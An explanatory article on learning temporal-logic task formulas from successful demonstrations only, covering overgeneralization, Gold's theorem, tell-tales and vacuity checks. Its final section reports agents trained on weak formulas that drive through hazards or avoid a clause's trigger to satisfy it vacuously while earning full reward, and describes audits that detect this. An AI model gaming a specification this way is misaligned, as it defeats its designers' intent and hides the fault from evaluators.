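# The Subset Principle and Overgeneralization in Learning Temporal Formulas from Successful Demonstrations

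## What does it mean to learn a temporal formula from successful demonstrations?

Specification learning means automatically inferring a precise description of a task from examples, which are usually recordings of a system as it runs. The description is usually a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen, what must never happen and in what order. When every recording comes from a successful run, researchers call the recordings demonstrations, and the learner has to work out the rules of the task from correct performances alone.

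A formula inferred from successful demonstrations can overgeneralize, meaning that it is true of every run the teacher gave but also of runs the teacher would have stopped. The subset principle, a rule first developed in the study of language acquisition, is one way to guard against this error.

### Why learn a formula at all?

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two ways to obtain a temporal formula for a robot. A person can supply it, either directly or with an aid such as structured English or a program that translates ordinary sentences. Alternatively, a program can learn it from examples of good behaviour, and possibly of bad behaviour too.

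Writing a temporal formula by hand can be difficult. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing specifications as tedious and error-prone, and the shortage of specifications as a widely recognized bottleneck for formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to check that a system meets its requirements. Often the people who know the task cannot write the formula. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give the example of a robot that fetches and delivers objects. Its user knows that every pickup must be followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between, but doesn't know how to express that in temporal logic. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, imagine marine scientists who want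 an underwater robot to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding the coral. Data from similar earlier missions already contain that task, and a program may be able to extract it.

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) list three uses for a formula. Software can construct a controller that provably satisfies it, a monitor can check runs against it, and it can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. Reinforcement learners also use formulas as side constraints. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) cites work that uses formulas to guide a policy (the learner's rule for choosing actions) and work that uses them to restrict it.

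An older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward itself from the demonstrations. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, repeat two criticisms of it: people may find the resulting reward functions hard to explain, and such functions cannot represent complex goals that extend over time. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, give an example in which it fails. A robot on a grid must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. A standard inverse method derived reward values from the demonstrations, and an agent that maximized those values recharged safely. When the team removed one recharging tile and kept everything else the same, including the rewards, the highest-scoring route ran through the lava. They prefer to describe a task as a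 set of acceptable runs, which can also serve as a reward of 1 for any run in the set and 0 for any other. A formula is a compact way to write down such a set.

### Traces and labels

A robot's position and speed change continuously during a run, but temporal formulas apply to a simpler record of the run, called a trace. A labelling function assigns to each state of the robot the statements that hold there, such as "the robot is in the lab", and the resulting finite sequence of labels is the trace. In the underwater mission, a successful trace might be "nothing, shipwreck, nothing, fish".

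A robot that moves for four steps can illustrate the subject. Each step has exactly one label, which is g if the robot is at the goal, h if it is in a hazard and n if it is in neither. There are therefore 3⁴ = 81 possible traces. In the trace gnnn, for example, the robot starts at the goal, then leaves and does not return. Most papers let several statements hold at the same step, but the definitions below are the same in either case.

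Tumova and colleagues note that some researchers sample a run by recording a new label only when something changes, while others record one at fixed intervals. With the first method, ngnn becomes ngn, and "next" means "after the next change". In the four-step robot example, each label represents one clock tick.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and its usual definition applies to infinite traces. Demonstrations are finite, so the relevant variant is LTLf, which is defined on finite traces. Its standard reference is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf formulas combine basic statements (here g, h and n) with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), and with four temporal operators. A formula is true or false at each step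 of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step.

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if another step follows and φ is true there. The trace ngnn satisfies X g.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at that step or at some later one. The trace nnng satisfies F g, though only at the last moment.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at that step and at every later one. The trace gnnn satisfies G ¬h, and gnhn does not.
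- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at that step or at some later one, and φ is true at every step before then. The trace nngh satisfies ¬h U g, since the robot reaches the goal before it meets any hazard. The hazard in the fourth step makes no difference.

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

X φ is false at the last step of a trace for every φ, even "true", because no step follows. At the last step of nnng, X g and X ¬g are both false, so ¬X g is not equivalent to X ¬g, although the two are equivalent on an endless trace. For this reason, *LeanLTL* (2025), which brings several temporal logics under one framework, has both a strong next, which is false at the last step, and a weak next, which is true there. X here always means the strong next.

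Some formulas also require less on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, G F g requires the robot to return to the goal again and again, and engineers use it to specify patrols. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it requires only that g hold at the last step. F G g reduces to the same condition.

Temporal operators can express more when combined with connectives. The delivery rule in Roy and Huang becomes G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), meaning that every pickup must be followed by a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. Because X is strong, a run that ends on a pickup violates the rule, as intended.

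For the four-step robot, let the intended task be F g ∧ G ¬h, which means that the robot must reach the goal at some point and never enter a hazard. This is stricter than ¬h U g, because nngh satisfies ¬h U g but violates the intended task. Robot tasks commonly have this form. Shah and colleagues build their task descriptions from conditions that must always hold (no collisions, for example), subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and constraints on the order of subtasks. The intended task has one condition that must always hold, one subtask that must eventually be completed, and no ordering constraints.

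### Comparing formulas

The language of a formula is the set of all traces that satisfy it, so for the four-step robot it is a subset of the 81 possible traces. The formula G ¬h excludes every trace containing h, which leaves 2⁴ = 16. One of these, nnnn, never reaches the goal, so the language of F g ∧ G ¬h has 15 traces. The language of F g alone has 65, because 16 of the 81 traces contain no g.

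A formula φ is more specific than a formula ψ if the language of φ is a strict subset of the language of ψ, meaning that every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, and at least one trace satisfies ψ but not φ. For example, F g ∧ G ¬h is more specific than F g. A formula that fewer traces satisfy is not always more specific. G ¬h has 16 traces and F g has 65, but neither is more specific than the other, because nnnn satisfies only G ¬h and ghnn satisfies only F g. Many pairs of formulas are incomparable in this way.

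Size is a separate measure. It is the number of nodes in the formula's tree, which places each operator above the parts it applies to. F g ∧ G ¬h has the nodes ∧, F, g, G, ¬ and h, so its size is 6. F and G count as one node each, although they abbreviate something longer. Roy and Huang treat a negated statement such as ¬h as a single leaf, which would make the size 5. Others count distinct subformulas, so a repeated part counts once. Neider and Roy illustrate the difference with (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), which has eight nodes as a tree but only six distinct subformulas.

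A longer formula is not necessarily stricter, and two formulas of the same size can accept very different sets of traces. Replacing ∧ with ∨ in the intended task leaves the formula's size at 6 but expands its language from 15 traces to 66.

### Why there are only successes

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) pose the learning problem in what has become its standard form. The learner receives a set of positive examples and a set of negative ones, and looks for a consistent formula, one that every positive example satisfies and no negative example does. Many formulas are consistent, and Neider and Gavran ask for one of the smallest, mainly because people find short formulas easier to read.

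Without negative examples, a formula is consistent if all the demonstrations satisfy it. Even the formula "true" is consistent, because every trace satisfies it.

Negative examples are often missing for good reasons. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point to medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting failures could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. They also note that an engineer who wants to understand a black-box system, one whose inner workings are hidden, can only run it and record what it does, so everything it does counts as a positive example. Expert demonstrations usually include only positive examples too, since an expert who shows someone how to set a table does not normally also show how to set it badly. Shah and colleagues extended their method to use unacceptable runs as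 well, but they assume that every expert demonstration is acceptable.

A learner can sometimes learn from failures that never happened. Roy and Huang's learner generates traces on which two candidate formulas disagree and asks a person which traces are acceptable. In experiments with a simulated teacher, it found all 36 target formulas, asking fewer than seven such questions on average after an initial sample of ten labelled traces. This method requires a teacher who can answer, so a learner that has only an archive of past missions cannot use it.

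Real archives also contain mistakes. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) handles traces corrupted by sensor faults or lost data by letting the learner consider every trace within a few label changes of the recorded one. The four-step robot has perfect sensors and an honest teacher, so only one difficulty remains.

### Three demonstrations

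Suppose the teacher has F g ∧ G ¬h in mind and gives three runs: gnnn, ngnn and nnng. The learner sees only these runs, not the formula or any failed runs. All three reach the goal and none enters a hazard, so they satisfy the intended formula, but they also satisfy other formulas.

| Consistent formula | Size | Four-step traces that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| F g | 2 | 65 |
| G ¬h | 3 | 16 |
| F g ∧ G ¬h | 6 | 15 |
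| F g ∧ G ¬h ∧ G(g → ¬X F g) | 14 | 4 |

The last formula also allows the robot to be at the goal for only one step. The teacher never intended this rule, but every demonstration happens to obey it. Besides the three demonstrations, the only trace that satisfies the formula is nngn.

The data don't show whether that extra rule is an accident or whether the absence of hazards is deliberate. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a learner watches someone set a dinner table and the dishes always go down before the cutlery. That order might be a social convention or a coincidence. In the table for the four-step robot, each row is a different guess about what the teacher wanted. All of them fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the learner can't choose among them from the demonstrations alone.

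## Why does "true" fit every successful demonstration, and do more demonstrations help?

More successful demonstrations can eliminate only formulas that forbid something the teacher allows, so they can never eliminate a formula that is wrong only because it allows too much. "True" is such a formula, since it allows every run.

### A success never refutes a weaker formula

Suppose φ is more specific than ψ. By definition, every demonstration that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so no demonstration can rule out ψ without also ruling out φ.

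Let φ be the formula the teacher has in mind. An honest teacher shows only runs that satisfy φ, and each of those runs also satisfies every formula weaker than φ. However many runs the teacher of the four-step robot shows, none will count against F g.

A successful demonstration can refute a formula that is too strict. If the learner has concluded that the robot may be at the goal for only one step, the teacher can refute this by showing nggn. An over-strict formula forbids some acceptable run, which the teacher may show at any time, whereas an over-weak formula is wrong only on runs that a teacher of successes never shows. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of the mathematical theory of learning from positive examples, states that a learner cannot detect an overgeneralized guess from such data.

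All six formulas in the following table fit gnnn, ngnn and nnng.

| Formula | What it demands | Size | Four-step traces it admits (of 81) | Can another success refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | nothing | 1 | 81 | no |
| F g | reach the goal at some point | 2 | 65 | no |
| G ¬h | never enter a hazard | 3 | 16 | no |
| F g ∧ G ¬h | both (the intended task) | 6 | 15 | no |
| n U (g ∧ ¬X F ¬n) | reach the goal once, otherwise only n | 9 | 4 | yes |
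| memorizing formula | be one of the three demonstrations | 44 | 3 | yes |

The nine-node formula requires the label to be n until a step labelled g, and no later step can have a label other than n. It is a shorter equivalent of the 14-node formula that limited the robot to one step at the goal. The memorizing formula describes each demonstration step by step and joins the descriptions with ∨. The description of gnnn is g ∧ X(n ∧ X(n ∧ X(n ∧ ¬X true))), where ¬X true means that no further step follows.

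The languages in the table are nested, except that F g and G ¬h are incomparable. The memorizing formula is more specific than the one-visit formula, which is more specific than the intended task, and so on up to "true". Further successes can move the learner up this order only as far as the intended task. If the learner has chosen F g, its formula admits 50 traces that enter the hazard, and more successes cannot rule out any of them.

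### Preferring the shortest formula makes matters worse

When several formulas are consistent with the data, Neider and Gavran choose the smallest. This rule is sensible when the data include failures. They point out that a learner with no limit on size can always separate the successes from the failures by using X operators to spell out the first place where each success differs from each failure. The resulting formula is consistent but overfits, because it describes accidents of the sample and misses the pattern. Preferring short formulas guards against this, and the failures rule out formulas that are too short, such as "true", which every failure satisfies.

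Neider and Gavran's definition allows the set of failures to be empty. In that case only the preference for brevity is left, and it favours the weakest formula. Neider and Roy note in their survey that the smallest formula consistent with positive examples alone is "true". Roy and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They describe the same problem in finite automata, machines that read a trace one label at a time and accept or reject it at the end. The smallest automaton that accepts all the successes has a single state and accepts every trace.

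Banning the symbol "true" does not help much. The shortest consistent formulas for the four-step robot are then F g, F n and ¬h, which have two nodes each. ¬h constrains only the first step and admits 54 of the 81 traces. Like "true", g → g holds on every trace. Neider and Gavran measure size by counting distinct subformulas, so g → g has size 2, the same as F g. Their algorithm returns whichever of the smallest formulas the solver happens to find, and they leave preferences among equally small formulas to future work.

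Extra demonstrations would help this learner little. The run gggg contains no n, so it would rule out F n, but F g, ¬h and g → g would fit every successful run. If "true" is available, the learner's answer never changes.

### Eventualities forbid almost nothing in a long run

F g may look like a reasonable partial description of the task, since it at least mentions the goal. How much it rules out depends on how long the runs are. A trace violates F g only if none of its labels is g. With three labels, two of the three possibilities at each step avoid g, so a share (2/3)^L of all traces of length L violate the formula, and it admits the remaining share

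1 − (2/3)^L.

F g holds on 80% of four-step traces, 98.3% of ten-step traces, and 99.97% of twenty-step traces. Safety conditions such as G ¬h hold on a smaller share of longer traces, because each additional step is another chance to violate them. At twenty steps, G ¬h holds on only 0.03% of traces. Among traces that satisfy F g, 15 of 65 also avoid the hazard at four steps, compared with about one in 3,300 at twenty.

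The effect is stronger when several statements can be true at the same step, as in most papers. Any given statement p is then true in half of the possible labels, so F p excludes only (1/2)^L of the traces of length L. This is about 6% at four steps and roughly one in a million at twenty.

Requiring a more elaborate event only delays the weakening. The formula F(g ∧ X g), which requires two consecutive steps at the goal, admits 26% of four-step traces but 83% of twenty-step traces. Any fixed pattern of labels appears in nearly all sufficiently long sequences, so a formula that requires only that the pattern appear somewhere admits nearly all long traces.

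These shares count every trace equally, but robots do not choose their labels at random. A robot in a building with one small hazard might satisfy F g many times without going near the hazard. The shares measure how little the formula forbids, while how often violations occur depends on what the robot is trying to do.

### Gold's theorem: examples without end

So far the learner has seen only three runs of four steps. The difficulty might disappear if the teacher never stopped giving demonstrations and the learner could keep revising its formula. E. Mark Gold studied this situation in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), partly to understand how children learn a language. His results apply to any sets of finite sequences, and therefore to sets of traces.

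In Gold's model, the learner knows a class of candidate languages, one of which is the target. The teacher presents a text, which is an endless sequence of examples that contains every member of the target at least once and nothing else. The examples can come in any order and can repeat. After each example, the learner names a candidate. It learns the target if it eventually names the correct language and never changes its answer again. It learns the class if it does this for every language in the class and every text for that language. The learner doesn't have to know when it has settled on the right answer, and in general it can't.

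The class of all finite languages, for example, is large but easy to learn in this sense. The learner guesses the set of examples it has seen so far, and once the teacher has shown every member, the guess is correct and stays correct. Gold proved that if even one infinite language is added to this class, no learner can learn every language in it.

The robot example shows why once we allow runs of any length. Let T be the intended task of reaching the goal and avoiding the hazard, F g ∧ G ¬h. For each number k, let T_k be the same task with the added requirement that the run finish within k steps. LTLf can express this deadline as ¬X…X true with k copies of X, which means the trace has at most k steps. T_4 contains 26 traces and T_5 contains 57. Each T_k is finite and more specific than T_{k+1}, and every trace in T belongs to some T_k.

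Suppose a learner can learn every T_k. The teacher repeats the 26 runs of T_4, and the learner must eventually answer T_4. The teacher then adds the 31 successful runs that last five steps. Everything shown so far also belongs to T_5, so the learner must eventually change its answer to T_5. The teacher adds the six-step runs, then the seven-step runs, and so on, each time waiting for the learner to give the matching answer. The learner therefore changes its answer infinitely often. Every run in T eventually appears, so the presentation is a text for T, but the learner never settles on T.

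The learner could avoid this by not switching its guess to T_k at some stage k, perhaps because it settles on T once it has seen enough runs. The teacher then stops adding longer runs and keeps repeating the ones already shown. This makes T_k the target, and the learner never identifies it. So any learner fails either on T or on at least one T_k.

A learner that always picks the most specific consistent formula in this class guesses a deadline equal to the longest run so far. It gets every T_k right, but when the target is T, it keeps extending the deadline. A learner that always picks the shortest consistent formula chooses T immediately, because T has six nodes and T_k has 9 + k. It therefore gets T right but every T_k wrong.

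### How far the theorem reaches

Gold's theorem applies to LTLf because LTLf can define every finite set of traces and can also define infinite languages. A formula for a finite set describes each trace exactly and joins the descriptions with ∨, as the memorizing formula does. Roy and colleagues state that the theorem covers both LTLf formulas and finite automata. They report that researchers studying learning from positive examples mostly turned to other models, such as hidden Markov models, which are easier to learn from such data.

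The argument also works without deadlines. The rule "reach the goal, avoid the hazard, and spend at most k steps at the goal" gives a growing chain of languages, one for each k, all of them infinite. The one-visit formula in the table is the case k = 1. If the teacher shows nggn, this formula fails and the limit becomes k = 2. A run with three steps at the goal then rules out k = 2, and no finite number of demonstrations ends the sequence.

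*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) identifies several ways psychologists and philosophers have misread the theorem. One misreading is that a complex enough grammar can make an individual language unlearnable. Every individual language is learnable, because a learner that always names that language succeeds. Whether a class of languages is learnable depends on how its languages relate to one another. An infinite class whose languages have no members in common is easy to learn, since a single example identifies the target. Another misreading is that the theorem applies only to an unbiased learner that tests every conceivable grammar. The proof applies to any rule that turns examples into guesses, so a bias towards short formulas, specific formulas or anything else can only change which languages in the class the learner will fail on.

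Random sampling does not make the class learnable. The proof relies on a malicious teacher, who waits for the learner to settle and then shows a longer run, whereas real demonstrations are more like random samples. But *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) strengthens an older result by Dana Angluin to cover random examples. If a class is unlearnable in Gold's sense, then for any learner there is some language in the class and some random source of examples from it on which, with probability at least one third, the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

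The theorem requires exact identification, but an engineer might accept a formula that is nearly right. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) treats exact identification as one of many ways to measure the distance between languages, and derives a necessary condition for learning under general metrics. The practical difference between T and T_100 may be small, since few runs last more than a hundred steps. The difference between T and F g is not small, and no number of successful demonstrations can separate them either.

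A learner that also sees failures can reach a correct formula. Suppose the teacher presents every possible trace, each marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The learner can arrange all LTLf formulas in a fixed list from shortest to longest and always guess the first one that fits. Only finitely many formulas come before the first correct one, and each of them misclassifies some trace. Once traces ruling out all of these formulas have appeared, the learner guesses the correct formula and keeps it. Gold used learners of this type, and this one essentially applies Neider and Gavran's preference for short formulas, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Given only successes, the same learner guesses "true" at the start and never changes its guess.

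### Tell-tales

Gold's theorem identifies some unlearnable classes, and in 1980 Angluin found the condition that separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. Her condition uses tell-tales. A tell-tale for a language is a finite set of its members that no more specific language in the class fully contains. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (Mousawi and Zilles, 2026) gives the theorem in its current form. The theorem applies to any class that a program can list and for which a program can decide whether a given sequence belongs to a given language. Such a class is learnable from positive examples if and only if some procedure can list, for each language, the members of a tell-tale. The formulas of LTLf meet both conditions for the theorem to apply.

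Suppose a learner settles on the language L after some finite set of examples, and a more specific candidate L′ contains all of those examples. A teacher whose target is L′ could have started with the same examples. Every later example would then belong to L′ and therefore to L, so the learner would never have a reason to leave L. To learn L and every such L′, the learner must not settle on L until it has seen a tell-tale, a set of examples from L that no more specific candidate contains in full.

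The condition is also sufficient, and Lange and colleagues sketch a learner that proves it. The learner goes through the candidates in a fixed order and guesses the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale members that the procedure has listed all appear among those examples. If the learner settles on L when the target language is K, then K contains the tell-tale of L and is a subset of L. By the definition of a tell-tale, K cannot be a proper subset of L, so the two are the same.

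T has no tell-tale in the class that also contains every T_k, because any finite set of successful runs has a longest run, and if that run has k steps, T_k contains the whole set.

The condition can be difficult to check. Mousawi and Zilles study languages generated by patterns of letters and variables, where all occurrences of a variable stand for strings of the same length, possibly empty. Earlier work had shown that the class is learnable from positive examples if the alphabet has at least three letters. The two-letter case was open until they found a pattern whose language has no tell-tale, again by constructing a growing chain of more specific languages whose union is the whole language. The two-letter class is learnable if the patterns have at most two blocks of variables.

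### Why a size bound restores learnability

If a class has finitely many languages, each language L in it has a tell-tale. For each more specific language in the class, L has a member that the other language lacks. Choosing one such member for each of these languages gives a finite set, because the class is finite, and no more specific language contains the whole set. If the class has no language more specific than L, any single member of L is a tell-tale.

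Fixing a size bound before learning begins makes the class of formulas finite. The labels g, h and n, the symbol "true", and the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U yield 96,404 formulas of at most six nodes and about 94 million of at most nine, many of them equivalent to one another. Gold's argument needs an infinite chain, which no finite class can contain, however large. With a limit of 20 nodes, the deadline formula for T_k fits only up to k = 11, and one successful run of twelve steps rules out every deadline of that form within the limit.

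Within a finite class, a learner that always chooses a most specific consistent formula will succeed. A demonstration of a run that the target allows eliminates every candidate that excludes that run. Once the demonstrations have eliminated every candidate that excludes some run the target allows, only the target and weaker formulas remain, so the learner chooses the target. Its earlier guesses may be wrong, but the subset principle keeps them from being strictly weaker than the target, because the target always fits the data and would be the more specific choice.

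This protection is not always available for infinite classes. Lange and colleagues report that some learnable classes cannot be learned by any learner that changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. To learn such a class, a learner must sometimes overgeneralize and then narrow its guess even though no example contradicts it.

For each of the six candidates in the table, a single run serves as a tell-tale. For the intended task, nggn is enough, because the only more specific candidates, the one-visit formula and the memorizing formula, both exclude it. For F g, hgnn works. If the teacher didn't mind hazards, the learner would find out only from a demonstration that went through one. For "true", hnnn works, since it enters the hazard and never reaches the goal.

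### What the guarantee takes for granted

This guarantee depends on two conditions that an ordinary set of demonstrations may not meet. One is that the class contains the intended formula. A bound of three nodes, for example, excludes the six-node F g ∧ G ¬h. Every successful run satisfies G ¬h and also n U g, which says that the label is n until the robot reaches the goal, so no number of successful demonstrations rules out either formula. The learner may settle on G ¬h, which permits a robot that never reaches the goal, or on n U g, which permits a robot that reaches the goal and then drives into the hazard. The labels matter as much as the bound, because if the teacher cares about speed and no label records it, no formula of any size expresses the task.

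The other condition is that the demonstrations eventually include every run the task allows, or at least enough of them to refute each rival formula. Of the 15 four-step runs that satisfy the intended task, 11 have more than one step at the goal, and any of these would refute the one-visit formula. A teacher who picked acceptable runs at random would soon produce one, but demonstrators rarely do that. An expert who considers the task done on reaching the goal has no reason to stay there or return, so runs such as nggn may never be demonstrated. In that case the one-visit formula will fit all the data however many demonstrations are added, and a learner that prefers specific formulas will keep it or a stricter one.

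Even a run that does occur may be rare. If one demonstration in a hundred includes a second step at the goal, the chance that a hundred demonstrations include none is about 37%, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Kalavasis and colleagues show that for finite classes the probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially as random examples accumulate. The rate depends on the source of the examples, so the probability falls slowly if the source seldom produces the decisive run.

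A text also contains no mistakes. If one faulty run, such as hgnn, were recorded as a success, it would permanently eliminate the intended formula and leave only F g and "true" among the six candidates.

### Producing new runs without naming the rule

Some users may only need a robot to produce new acceptable runs, which is easier than learning the formula. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) require that, from some point on, the learner output only new members of the target, without having to name it. Their algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists that are unlearnable in Gold's sense. It keeps a sequence of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and takes its output from the last. After finitely many examples the target is in the sequence, so the last candidate is either the target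 or a subset of it, and all of its members are acceptable.

The algorithm may generate only a small part of the target. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for unlearnable classes, no generator of a very general type, which includes any program that writes its output one symbol at a time, can eventually produce all the unseen members of the target and nothing else. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a generator can still always cover at least half of the target by a standard measure of density, but no higher guarantee is possible. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) applies a stricter measure, which requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. For each value from zero to one half, it constructs a family with a target on which that value is the best possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language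 Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages for which allowing invalid output at any rate does not improve breadth. With negative examples, Kalavasis and colleagues obtain full breadth for any countable collection. Without them, such a generator is of little use to a monitor that must judge runs produced by someone else, since a run that the generator never outputs may still be acceptable.

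## What does an agent do with a formula that is too weak, and how is the weakness detected?

No successful demonstration can show that F g is too weak, so the error appears only when someone uses the formula. The most direct use is as a reward, where the robot receives 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a study of agents trained on temporal formulas, calls this sparse acceptance. An agent maximizes such a reward by maximizing the probability that its run satisfies the formula, and nothing else about the run affects the reward.

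### Training the robot on a weak formula

Suppose the four-step robot starts next to a hazard, with the goal on the far side. Driving through the hazard takes two moves and driving around it takes three. A four-step run has time for three moves, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. To drive around, the robot must succeed on all three moves, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. To drive through, it needs only two successes in three attempts, which has probability 0.972. The table shows the expected reward of three policies under four formulas.

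| Formula used as the reward | Stand still | Drive around | Drive through |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G ¬h | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| F g | 0 | 0.729 | 0.972 |
| F g ∧ G ¬h | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |

When the formula is "true", every policy scores 1, so the score can't guide training and the robot ends up with whatever behaviour the algorithm happens to produce. Under G ¬h, a robot that never moves scores as well as any other. Under F g, the best of the three policies drives through the hazard, and a better training algorithm would only find that policy more reliably. The hazardous route scores higher because it is shorter, which leaves time to recover from a failed move. If moves never failed, both routes would score 1 and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

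### A rule whose condition never arises

F g is weak because it leaves something out. A formula can also include everything that matters and still require nothing of a particular run. The rule G(act → F reset) means that whenever the robot performs an action, a reset must follow. An implication is true wherever its condition is false, so a robot that never performs the action satisfies the rule without resetting anything. Similarly, a robot that never picks anything up satisfies Roy and Huang's delivery rule.

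The successful demonstrations gnnn, ngnn and nnng never enter the hazard, so they satisfy G(h → ψ) for every formula ψ. They satisfy both G(h → X g), which requires the robot to go from the hazard straight to the goal, and G(h → ¬X g), which forbids it. Together these two rules are equivalent to G ¬h, the safety rule that the teacher intended, but either one alone is too weak because it allows some runs that enter the hazard.

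### Checking the formula by itself

Trivially true formulas are the easiest to detect. A formula is trivially true exactly when no trace satisfies its negation, so a program can detect one by searching for a trace that satisfies the negation and finding none. For example, no trace satisfies g ∧ ¬g, the negation of g → g. *LTL Satisfiability Checking* recommends that verification tools run this search as a sanity check, and that they also search for a trace satisfying the formula itself, since a specification that no trace satisfies is certainly a mistake too.

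The search has to use finite traces. F ¬X true means that the trace has a last step, so it holds on every finite trace and on no infinite one. Software built for infinite traces would miss that this formula is trivially true for a robot whose runs end. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that deciding satisfiability is PSPACE-complete on finite traces, as it is on infinite ones. The memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known algorithm can take exponential time.

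In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues extend the idea to formulas with a redundant part. One of their examples, G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant), requires a grant to follow whether or not the system is busy, so the mention of "busy" adds nothing. They call such formulas inherently vacuous and show that deciding whether a formula is inherently vacuous also takes only polynomial memory.

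F g passes both checks. The trace nnnn satisfies its negation, and it has no redundant part.

### Replacing a part to see whether it matters

G(act → F reset) also passes both checks, because its flaw appears only in a system that never performs the action. Vacuity detection therefore examines the formula together with the system. It comes from model checking, in which a program proves that every run of a system satisfies a formula. Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that most model checkers give a counterexample when a check fails but no evidence when it succeeds, although a successful check can also hide an error.

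Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, cite the experience of Beer and colleagues, who gave the first formal treatment of vacuity in 1997. About 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, note reports that engineers do not regard all the vacuities found in practice as problems. They also note that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms, so users may wait a long time for a warning they don't care about.

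The standard test replaces one part of the formula with the constant that makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. This is "false" if the part lies under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd. If the system still satisfies the altered formula, the part made no difference to the original result.

The implication act → F reset is short for ¬act ∨ F reset, so "act" is negated and "reset" is not. Replacing "reset" with "false" makes F reset impossible and leaves G ¬act. Replacing "act" with "true" leaves G F reset, which on a finite trace requires only that the last step be a reset. In the table, a is a step with the action, r is a step with a reset, and n is a step with neither.

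| Run | Original rule, G(a → F r) | "Reset" replaced, G ¬a | "Act" replaced, G F r |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnnn | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| narn | satisfied | violated | violated |
| nanr | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

The run nnnn would satisfy the rule even if resets were impossible, so the reset requirement made no difference to it. In narn, both the condition and the requirement mattered. In nanr, the condition made no difference. This result is specific to finite traces, where a run that ends on a reset satisfies the requirement whether or not anything triggered it.

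Ball and Kupferman extend the test from whole systems to finite sets of runs, such as a learner's archive of demonstrations. A set passes vacuously if the same altered formula holds on every run in it. The vacuity is strong if no run of the system could make the altered part of the formula matter, and weak if some run could but none of the tested runs did. Weak vacuity may only mean that more tests are needed. A learner that cannot request more runs cannot tell the two apart.

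For the four-step robot, the test shows that G(h → F g) is vacuous. Replacing g with "false" gives G ¬h, a stronger formula that all three demonstrations also satisfy. G ¬h is half of the intended task.

An agent that uses this test still needs to search for a trace that violates the formula. In g → g, replacing the first g with "true" gives g, which fails on ngnn, and replacing the second with "false" gives ¬g, which fails on gnnn. By this test, both parts matter, even though g → g is true on every trace. A variant that changes all copies of a part together catches this, but it can take longer. On a set of runs, replacing one occurrence at a time takes polynomial time, while the best method Ball and Kupferman give for the variant is only known to run in polynomial memory.

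Engineers still use vacuity checks on new specifications. *LASA* (2025), for example, applies one to hardware security properties that language models write.

### Auditing trained agents

A trained agent chooses its own runs, so it can make a clause vacuous by avoiding the situation that the clause addresses. Bacchiani studies this in FrozenLake, a standard training environment in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. The formula is

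F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

whose first two clauses have the same form as the task of the four-step robot. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One visits the "act" cell and later the "reset" cell, and the other avoids "act" altogether. Both satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same task reward, so a standard evaluation cannot distinguish them. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act, which the path that avoids "act" still satisfies and the other one violates.

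To apply this test to a policy that varies from run to run, Bacchiani defines the conditional vacuity score

V_ψ(π) = 1 − Pr[I = 1 | τ ⊨ φ],

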